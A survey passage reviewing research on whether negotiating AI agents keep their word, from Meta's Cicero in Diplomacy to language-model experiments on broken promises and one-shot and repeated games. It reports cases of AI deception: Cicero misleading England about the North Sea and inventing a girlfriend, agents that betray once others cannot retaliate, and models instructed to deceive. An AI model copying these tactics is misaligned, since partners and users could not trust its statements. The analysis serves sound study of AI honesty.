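The gains from higher cooperation were divided unequally. In 12 of the 22 games where the robot could announce its plans, it proposed that it always get the squares, while people demanded this for themselves in only four. Across all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 per round and its partners earned $0.61. People who could talk freely with another person in the same game earned $1.08 each.

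## Negotiating agents that plan first and speak from the plan

S# can put its plans into words because it chooses among only thirteen experts and has a fixed list of sentences for them. The board game Diplomacy allows far too many plans for such a list. Meta's 2022 Diplomacy agent, Cicero, chooses its moves first and then has a language model write messages to fit them.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. A unit usually needs support from other units to push an enemy out of a region, and another player's units can provide it. Players therefore need allies, although each is trying to win alone, and no rule makes them keep their promises. One betrayal can leave the victim too weak to retaliate,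 unlike in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where every round is the same.

### How Cicero writes a message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a cycle that Cicero repeats throughout the negotiations:

1. A planning program predicts what the other players will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses Cicero's own move.
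3. It chooses a move for the recipient of the next message. Among the moves the recipient is reasonably likely to make, it picks the best one for Cicero.
4. A language model writes a message based on these two moves, which together form the "intent".
5. Filters discard bad messages.

If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, for example, the language model might ask for that support.

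The planner assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy *πᵢ*, a set of probabilities over possible moves, to maximize

*Uᵢ* = *uᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *π*₋ᵢ) − *λ* *D*(*πᵢ* ‖ *τᵢ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the player's expected result given the other players' policies, *π*₋ᵢ. The policy *τᵢ* is what a typical human would do after the same conversation, and *D* measures how far *πᵢ* departs from it. The planner predicts that players will act as people who talk that way usually do when *λ* is large, and that they will do whatever benefits them most when it is small. Cicero gives a promise less weight when the speaker would gain by breaking it, without ever labeling the message true or false. This is close to testing whether the promise is self-committing.

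Cicero's language model learned from 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages, many of them lies. Meta used a second model to label each message with the moves it appeared to announce. If a person promised support and then attacked, the label was ideally "support", so Cicero could learn to promise support when it planned to give it. If Meta had used the moves that followed as labels, Cicero would have learned to promise support when planning an attack.

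To train the labeling model, Brown, Dinan and colleagues removed the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). They found these turns by calculating how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. In a test on 194 messages, 97% of the resulting labels contained the right orders, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

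Expert players then judged messages written for 126 situations. They rated 93% of Cicero's messages as consistent with its planned moves, compared with 83% for a version given the board but not the plan, and 76% for one given only the conversation. The experts were members of the research team but did not know which version had written which message.

These ratings came before the filters, which removed a large share of what the language model wrote.

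| Filter | What it removes | How much it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Contradictions, factual errors and irrelevant replies | 53% of messages in live games |
| Mismatch with the plan | Messages that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely | 19% of messages in live games |
| Strategic value | The three worst of eight candidate messages | Calibrated to apply about 15% of the time |

The second filter bears most directly on honesty. In a test on 1,013 messages, experts had found 20 that did not match the plan, and the filter caught 65% of them.

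The third filter limits what Cicero reveals. If Cicero plans to attack a player, telling that player would help them defend. The filter estimates how each message would change the recipient's move and rejects the messages that would hurt Cicero most. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they will play rock. Cicero can therefore conceal an attack while sending the player only true messages. S#, by contrast, does not choose its messages by their effect on its partner.

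Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose members were not told that an AI was taking part. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

### How a true message becomes false

Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to support England's move into Belgium and says so. Germany then makes a better offer, and Cicero now plans to help Germany take Belgium instead. The message to England was sincere when Cicero sent it, but Cicero no longer plans to keep its promise. Unless Cicero sends a correction, England will give its orders expecting support.

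What Cicero has already said has only a small influence on its final choice. It picks the move *a* that maximizes

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*)

where *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human would make that move after the same conversation, and *λ* is 0.003. Suppose that breaking a promise is 100 times less likely, by this measure, than keeping it. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty for breaking the promise is 4.6 × 0.003, or about 0.014. Cicero will break it if doing so raises its expected share of the final score by more than 1.4 percentage points. An average player's share is 14.3%.

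The calculation also leaves out much of the harm an agent does itself by breaking a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

Promises about later turns are even less connected to a plan, because the planner chooses moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model receives a prediction of what a human would do. If Cicero offers a lasting alliance, it has no long-term plan for the offer to match.

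The speed of the league's five-minute negotiations caused another problem. Cicero used a separate process to talk to each player, and only a message from that player could interrupt it. So Cicero could finish writing to England after a message from Germany had already given it reason to change its plan.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, tweeted that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" but "sometimes it changes its mind", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. The team likewise wrote on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero does not always follow through but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. By this standard, a message is a lie only if it contradicts Cicero's plan when it is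 sent.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, use a broader standard. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions. They searched Meta's published game records and found several cases that they consider deceptive:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany once England was convinced.
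- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

They also cite a case that Meta's Emily Dinan had made public. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

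The North Sea case is the hardest to explain on Meta's account. Park and colleagues point out that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero promised to protect England only after it had agreed to the attack. The promise may still have come from a design fault, since it concerned what Cicero would do if someone invaded later, and Cicero's planner did not choose moves for later turns. Under Park and colleagues' definition, such a fault would not matter much, because England was misled in a way that helped Cicero win.

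Cicero's message about a girlfriend is false, but the planner could not have made it honest because the message has nothing to do with Cicero's moves. The language model invented personal details because its training data was full of people chatting about their lives. Brown and colleagues knew this and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it.

Park and colleagues call Cicero an "expert liar" and write that it "systematically" betrayed its allies. Their examples show that Cicero could mislead people in ways that helped it, but not how often it did so, because Park and colleagues did not count how many promises it kept.

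#### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, counted broken commitments in 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that an AI was present. Cicero won 20 of the games. A program extracted the moves that players committed to in their messages and compared them with the orders they submitted. It recorded a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from the orders, whatever the reason.

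| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this count, people broke commitments more often than Cicero did, but they suspected lies from Cicero about twice as often as from one another.

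These percentages are shares of all messages, including greetings, questions and gossip, so they are much lower than the rate of broken promises would be. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments the program reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. The comparison between people and Cicero still holds if the program made these errors equally often for both, but it may not have, because the two may phrase their commitments differently.

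The program could detect only promises about particular moves. It could not tell when a player had betrayed an alliance, and it looked back no further than the previous message. Most of Park and colleagues' examples involve broader promises of this kind, such as alliances, so a low count does not contradict them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked people to mark their own lies. People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%), more than three times the number of broken commitments the program found in people's messages. Many of these lies must have been of kinds that comparing messages with moves cannot catch, such as false statements about other players. The researchers had no such labels for Cicero, so the study shows how often its messages differed from its moves, but not how often they contradicted its plan when it sent them.

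| Source | What it counts as dishonest | Evidence about Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's team | A message that intentionally contradicts the current plan | 93% of unfiltered messages fitted the plan |
| Park and colleagues | A pattern of causing false beliefs to achieve another goal | Selected examples, without a rate |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | A promised move missing from the final orders | 0.76% of messages to people |

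These findings are compatible because Cicero's messages usually matched its plan, but the plan could change within minutes, and some messages were not based on any plan. "Largely honest" is a fair description of its statements about its next move, but not of its alliances.

#### Whether the messages helped Cicero win

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with some copies able to send messages and the others silent. The best form of communication gained a player only 0.2 more supply centers than sending random messages, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Players adopted moves they had not planned 10.9% of the time when Cicero suggested them and 21.1% of the time when another person did.

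Jonathan May, one of the researchers, goes further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), saying that Cicero's talk does not reflect what it is doing. That is hard to reconcile with the expert ratings and with his own team's low count of broken commitments. The messages also seem to have had some effect in the league. Brown and colleagues found that Cicero's final orders there coordinated support with other players more effectively than the orders it would have given before any talk, though pairs of people coordinated better than Cicero did.

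### Agreements, betrayal and punishment

Cicero's design gives it little reason to protect its reputation. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, tested what happens when agents remember broken agreements and respond to them. In their paper, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, agents exchange formal contracts instead of sentences. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair of sets (*Rᵢ*, *Rⱼ*) containing the moves each player may make in the next turn. A player who makes a move outside their set breaks the contract.

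The agents used one of two protocols:

- Under *Mutual Proposal*, the only possible contract is peace, meaning that neither player attacks the other's units or supply centers. It takes effect if both propose it.
- Under *Propose-Choose*, each agent can propose an exact pair of moves to every other agent. Each then chooses one of the contracts on offer, and two agents have a deal if they choose the same one.

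The agents simulated how the game might continue under different contracts and used the Nash bargaining solution to find deals that were good for both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal.

Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and added agents that broke them. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then ignores it. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the most profitable response, which may mean breaking the contract itself. Against agents that always kept their word, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

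Two kinds of agents defended themselves. Binary Negotiators refused to make any more agreements with a player who had broken one. Sanctioning Agents attacked the offender by choosing moves that maximize

*Vᵢ* − *α* *Vⱼ*

where *Vᵢ* is the agent's own chance of winning, *Vⱼ* is the offender's, and *α* was 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the offender 25%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. An ordinary agent would choose the first. A Sanctioning Agent would choose the second, because 0.18 − 0.15 is greater than 0.20 − 0.25. It gives up two percentage points of its own chance to take ten from the offender. Both kinds of defender kept up their response until the end of the game, whereas S# forgives its partner once the betrayal has become unprofitable.

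Refusing to deal with offenders greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators. Sanctions worked better, and when most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won more often than the deviators.

These deviators broke contracts for even a slight gain, which made them easy to deter. Kramár and colleagues therefore created a Learned Deviator that keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from betrayal is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tuned both thresholds so that it would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

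| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a betrayal that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Punishment thus led agents to keep almost all their agreements, but the Learned Deviator waited to betray other players until they could do little about it, much as selfish players defect in a known last round. Even an agent that has kept 99.8% of its contracts could therefore be about to break the one that decides the game.

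The arrangement was also not fully stable, as Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only near an equilibrium. Punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so an agent that keeps learning may stop punishing and leave it to others, or start breaking contracts itself.

Their agents also had an advantage over negotiators who use ordinary language, because a formal contract specifies exactly what each side promised and an agent always knows when its partner has broken one. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program had to detect broken promises from English sentences, and about half of the breaches it reported had not happened. Agents that punished partners on such evidence would often attack honest ones.

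### Language models as negotiators

Cicero combined a small language model with a planner built for Diplomacy. By 2025, general-purpose language models could choose the moves as well as write the messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model on the game, and finds that even the smaller of these models can complete a game without special training.

The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept promises of defense and neutrality more often. These figures are shares of promises, so they are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models understand how promises limit their strategy, because they keep the ones that restrict them least. A simpler explanation is that the models may have forgotten their promises or made mistakes.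 This would break many promises of support and few of neutrality, because a player must give a specific order that fits an ally's move to support it, but can stay neutral without giving any particular order.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers both promises and private reasoning in a simpler game based on Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but agreements are not binding. Players can also strengthen one another by sending troops.

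When one of these agents opens a negotiation, it first writes a private plan of one to three sentences, which is part of the language model's input each time it writes a message. The plan is a negotiating strategy, which can be to mislead the other player, whereas Cicero's plan was a set of moves for the message to match.

In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed it, Yellow, unlike S#, pretended to forgive in order to get more help. It used Blue's support for several more turns, then betrayed Blue to win.

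Forty people played 82 games, each against three agents based on models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with agents in place of the people. They measured the share of agreements each player kept and the share of negotiations in which that player was deceptive. GPT-5.2 judged deception from the messages and the agents' private reasons, which were not available for people.

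| Player | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | Not measured | 41.5% |
| Mixed group of models | 70.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 31.2% | 44.6% |

The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than the agents. The results support this for Gemini 3.1 Pro (*p* = 0.00062) but not for the mixed group (*p* = 0.43). People and the mixed group also made different kinds of agreement, with people promising to send troops only 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the mixed group.

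Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mixed group but was deceptive in more of its negotiations. A player can carry out every action it promised while hiding its objective or its next target, so a partner who checked only whether it kept its promises would miss the deception.

In another experiment with 162 starting positions, O'Neill and colleagues changed the instructions for one agent in each game or prevented it from negotiating.

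| Change | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
| Always negotiate with the same partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| Ask for more favorable deals | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Seek more troops from others | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

The instruction to deceive roughly quadrupled the rate of deception but lowered the share of agreements kept by only 8.4 percentage points, so most of the added deception must have taken forms other than broken agreements. The instruction was to convince others that actions that helped the agent also helped them, which an agent can do without promising anything.

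Agents with this instruction won significantly more often than those without it (*p* = 0.017). But agents that sought more troops won almost as often, with hardly any increase in deception, so lying was not the only way to improve. The benefit also depends on how opponents respond. These opponents were language models that accepted about two-thirds of their deals without a counteroffer. Unlike Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents, they were not programmed to punish broken agreements.

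Agents that always returned to the same partner kept more agreements and deceived much less, which fits the theory that repeated dealings make promises more credible. But their instructions were to choose an ally and stay with it whatever happened, so they may have been following those instructions more than protecting a reputation.

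## One-shot tests of whether language models keep announced promises

S# takes its sentences from the expert it is following, and Cicero's language model receives the planned moves before it writes. When one language model both sends the message and chooses the action, nothing in its design makes the two match. The announcement is only part of the model's input when it chooses an action, and may affect that choice a lot or not at all.

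One-shot games, which are played only once, are the simplest way to test how much a promise affects what a language model does, because nobody can punish a broken promise in a later round.

Recent models also rarely cooperate by default. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, and all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Most of them switched to full cooperation when told that the other player was similar enough to them. If a model that usually defects promised to cooperate and then did, its default behavior would not explain the choice.

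### Six games with assigned promises

The largest one-shot test is in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. Shi and colleagues gave nine models an announcement and then let them choose whether to act on it, using six games for groups of three to five players.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 if anyone volunteers, and everyone gets −5 if nobody does |
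| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill, to which each dish adds 2 or 8 |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half of the players go and −5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The player's own catch, or 0 for everyone if the total is more than three fish per player |
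| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens out of 5 | The tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice the player's own |

Each test involved only one language model. The prompt contained the rules, what the model had "publicly announced", a summary of what the other players had announced, and the model's goal, which was to maximize its final payout. The researchers had written all of the announcements, and the other players did not exist.

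Shi and colleagues tested every combination of the model's own announcement and the summary of the others' announcements, for a total of 756 situations per model. They asked for five answers in each situation and took the most common one as the model's decision.

### Four kinds of broken promise

Shi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of broken promise, according to whether breaking it helps or harms the player and whether it helps or harms the group. In each case, they compare the outcome with what would have happened if the player had kept its word.

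| Kind | Effect on the player's own payoff | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | Better or unchanged |
| Selfish | Better | Worse |
| Altruistic | Worse or unchanged | Better |
| Sabotaging | Worse or unchanged | Worse or unchanged |

Suppose three players in a Public Goods game each announce that they will contribute 5 tokens. If they all do, the pool of 15 tokens grows to 22.5 and each player gets 7.5. If one player keeps its 5 tokens instead, the pool of 10 grows to 15, so that player ends up with 10 tokens and the other two with 5 each. The group's total falls from 22.5 to 20. Breaking the promise is therefore selfish. The same is true of breaking a promise to contribute any positive amount in this game, because each token a player withholds leaves it half a token better off and each of the other two half a token worse off.

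In the fishing game (Tragedy of the Commons), a player can gain by breaking a promise without harming the others. Suppose three players share a lake that collapses if their total catch exceeds 9, leaving everyone with nothing. One has announced a catch of 2 fish and the others 4 each, so if everyone keeps their word, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. If the first player catches 1 fish instead and the others keep their word, the lake survives and all three get their catch, which makes this a win-win deviation. Catching none would be altruistic, since it would save the lake for the others but earn the player nothing.

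The name "win-win" is too favorable for some of the cases it covers. If a player announces 0 fish but takes 5 from a lake with enough to spare, the case counts as win-win even though the other players gain nothing. The study's summary for the ICLR conference uses the name "strategic" for this category, which fits such cases better.

All four labels also assume that the other players do what they announced. In a Volunteer's Dilemma where two of three players have announced they will volunteer, either one can withdraw and gain 1 without harming the group. If both withdraw, nobody volunteers and all three get −5. The labels can also be too harsh, since a lone volunteer who withdraws counts as sabotaging even though it may have hoped that someone else would step in.

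### How often the models broke their word

On average, the models broke 56.6% of the announcements. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that covers the same experiment in more detail, also reports how often each model took each kind of opportunity to deviate. The win-win rate, for example, is the number of win-win deviations a model made divided by the number of situations in which at least one such deviation was available.

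| Model | Promises broken | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 95% | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 96% | 54% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 91% | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 67% | 22% | 49% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 68% | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 53% | 52% | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 82% | 44% | 21% | 5% |
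| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 68% | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 36% | 10% | 28% | 25% |
| Average | 56.6% | 72.9% | 38.4% | 27.7% | 19.3% |

Shi infers from the averages that most models are more willing to break a promise when nobody else suffers. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model can pass up a selfish opportunity just by choosing a more profitable action. In the Weakest Link game, suppose a player has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 2. Keeping its promise would earn the player 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. An effort of 1 would earn it 1 and lower the group's minimum, so a selfish opportunity exists. But an effort of 2 would earn it 2 and harm nobody. A model that picks 2 is counted as passing up a selfish opportunity, even though it chose the most profitable action.

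In the Public Goods game and the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, every profitable deviation harms the group. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took nearly every selfish opportunity in these two games, so restraint explains little of why their overall selfish rates were no higher than 54%.

### What the 56.6% means

A rate of 56.6% may sound like the record of a habitual liar, but the number depends heavily on how the experiment counts. For each set of announcements by the others, the experiment includes one situation for every announcement the model could have made. Consider an agent that disregards its own announcement completely. In a game with two actions, it does the same thing whichever action it has announced, so it breaks exactly half of its promises. With six possible actions, it breaks five out of six. Three of the games have two actions and three have six, and each game counts equally, so the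 agent's overall rate is

(3 × 50% + 3 × 83.3%) / 6 = 66.7%

GPT-5-mini scored 66.7% at every group size. In 83% of its broken promises, the explanation it gave did not mention the announcement at all.

An agent that did exactly what the prompt asked would score about the same, because its most profitable action depends on what the others do, not on its own earlier announcement. The average model kept only about ten percentage points more of its promises than a model that ignored them would have. This is weak evidence that the models look for chances to deceive, but much better evidence that an announcement they are shown has little influence on what they do, which is still a problem for a partner who has to rely on it.

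Shi and colleagues also report that the average rate of broken promises hardly changed with group size, which they take as a sign that the behavior is robust. But by the same arithmetic, an agent that ignored its announcements would score 66.7% in a group of any size.

Equal weighting also includes many promises that nobody would want the model to keep. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is pleasant only when fewer than half of the players go. If everyone has announced that they will go, each can expect a payoff of −5. A player who stays home gets 0 and makes nobody worse off. The experiment counts this as a lie, though most people would call it a sensible change of plan. A group that could talk freely would probably not have settled on those announcements.

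Two models can break their announcements equally often and still behave in opposite ways. In the three-player Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each broke half of their announcements. GPT-5 broke every promise to be considerate, while DeepSeek broke every announcement that it would be inconsiderate. This implies that GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish and DeepSeek always ordered the cheap one.

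In the bar game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in 23 of 24 situations, much like the imaginary reverser described earlier. If the other players had kept their word, these reversals would have raised its payoff 12 times and lowered it 11 times, so the pursuit of a higher payoff can't explain them.

A low rate of broken promises is not always a sign of honesty. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises by far, and it kept every one in the three-player Public Goods game, even though this lost it tokens. But it also kept nearly all of its promises in the Weakest Link game, including many promises of effort that was wasted because another player had announced less. It may have given weight to keeping promises, or it may have failed to work out the better action. It was also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 22% of situations.

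### Promises the models did not make

Shi assigned the announcements so that every model would have the same opportunities to break them. If the models had written their own, they would have promised different things and so faced different temptations. A model that never promised anything against its interest could have looked honest without being tested. With assigned announcements, the experiment measures only whether a model departs from the announcement it was given. Because the games are symmetric, one model can also stand in for every player, which made it practical to cover every situation.

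The drawback, as Shi acknowledges, is that an agent might treat its own promises differently. Research on people suggests that this could matter. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because they want to keep their word or because they dislike disappointing someone who expects something of them. After the promises were made, some participants switched to a partner who had received a promise from someone else. The new partner's raised expectations did not make them more cooperative. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, though other economists dispute this.

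If language models have learned anything similar from human writing, an assigned promise may be a poor substitute for one they made themselves. The prompt told them that they had made the announcement, but it included no earlier message from them and gave no reason for the announcement. No other player had heard the promise, and nobody lost anything when the models broke it.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had models play two-player games in the style of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an added stage in which the model could write any message to the other player. They varied how useful it would be to mislead the other player, but did not ask the models to deceive.

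Every model misrepresented its actions in at least some conditions, and in general the models did so more often when it would benefit them, as one would expect of a selfish speaker under Farrell and Rabin's theory. Models that were better at reasoning also tended to deceive more. Taylor and Bergen see a possible trade-off between reasoning ability and honesty, but developers also trained these models differently in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning ability.

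These results suggest that the assigned announcements are not the only cause of broken promises. They do not confirm the 56.6% figure, because models that choose their own words also choose how often being truthful would lower their payoff. When Shi and colleagues later let models write their own announcements over ten rounds, the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

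### Prompts that stress honesty

The instruction to maximize the payout is the other obvious possible cause. Shi and colleagues used it throughout, so their experiment can't show how the models would have behaved if the prompt had told them to keep their word.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a one-shot test of advice, did vary this part of the prompt and included newer models. It turned Crawford and Sobel's model of vague talk into a benchmark. A language model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends one message about it to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the language model's payoff is highest when the receiver's choice exceeds the true number by *b*. One prompt simply stated these payoffs, another told the model to maximize its own, and a third said that accurate and honest communication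 was important.

Crawford and Sobel's theory specifies exactly how much a sender can credibly reveal. With *b* = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, meaning "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The receiver responds with the middle of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 would like the receiver to choose 0.38, which is equally far from both responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Senders who see lower numbers prefer the first message and those who see higher numbers prefer the second, so nobody gains by lying.

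The models instead reported the true number plus *b*, so a model that saw 0.50 would report 0.62. The table compares the amount of information in their messages with the theoretical limit, on a scale where 1 means the message reveals the number completely.

| *b* | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
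| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages cover seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Hasani Balyani and colleagues left out Llama-3.3-70B because too many of its answers broke the required format.

Nearly all of these messages were literally false, but they still revealed almost everything the model knew. A receiver who knew that the model exaggerated by *b* could subtract *b* and recover the truth, so the exaggeration would gain the model nothing. The receiver in the study was a program fitted to each model's messages, so it could learn to do this. A person who met such an advisor for the first time and took 0.62 at face value would choose the action that gave the advisor the highest payoff.

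Stressing honesty made almost no difference compared with telling the models to maximize their payoff. With *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports under the three prompts were within 0.002 of the exaggerated value. Lack of ability does not fully explain the models' failure to be vague, because the four newer reasoning models could name a correct interval when a prompt told them how many intervals the equilibrium had. They did so in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the value of *b*. The older models almost never did.

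A request for honesty might still make models keep their promises. An advisor reports a fact that is already fixed, whereas a player who has announced an action can still make the announcement true. All three prompts also stated the payoff rule, which may have led the models toward the same calculation. Instructions can have a large effect in other settings, as the instruction to deceive did in O'Neill and colleagues' game. Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave an agent a deceptive persona in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and it defected nearly all the time, whether or not it could send messages.

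Agents also send false messages when they are not told to maximize a payoff. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and talked freely. The prompt did not mention strategy or deception. The researchers classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents shared goals and 21.65% when they competed. They judged the messages against what the agents had observed, so the figures don't measure broken promises. Agents with shared goals have little to gain by misleading one another, and some of their messages classed as deceptive may be inventions or mistakes.

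Even a message without a stated intention can change what a model does. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models exchanged numbers before one-shot games, and the effect on cooperation depended on the model, the game and the personality assigned in the prompt. Random numbers could lower cooperation even between two agents with cooperative personalities. By contrast, the announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* stated an action in plain words but often had no visible effect.

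## Repeated play between language models that can send messages

Promises should be more credible in repeated games, where a partner can respond to a broken one. Three experiments from 2026 let language models exchange messages over many rounds.

Shi and colleagues followed their study of assigned promises with *When Agents Lie*, in which groups of five agents wrote their own announcements in the same six games. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma and groups of four share a resource, and told some agents that they could deceive others. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compared how often small models changed their action from one round to the next in games with and without messages.

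| | Shi and colleagues | Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Lorè and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama-4-Maverick | Gemma-3-12B | Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Rounds | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Instructions about messages | None about lying | One type of agent may mislead others | Agents must not reveal their action |
| When the agent writes | After planning and before acting | After choosing its action, for others to read before the next round | Before acting |
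| Can a researcher check messages against actions? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

The meaning of a false message depends on when the agent sends it. Shi and colleagues' agents sent messages before acting, so an agent could announce an action sincerely and then choose another. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' agents reported choices they had already made, so a change of plan could not explain a false report, and the report could influence other agents only in the next round.

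### Broken promises in six games

Shi and colleagues' agents wrote their private plans, then made announcements in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements. At the end of each round, each agent rated every other agent's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings became part of its input when it planned the next round. Every group played its ten-round game 20 times.

The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model.

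| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

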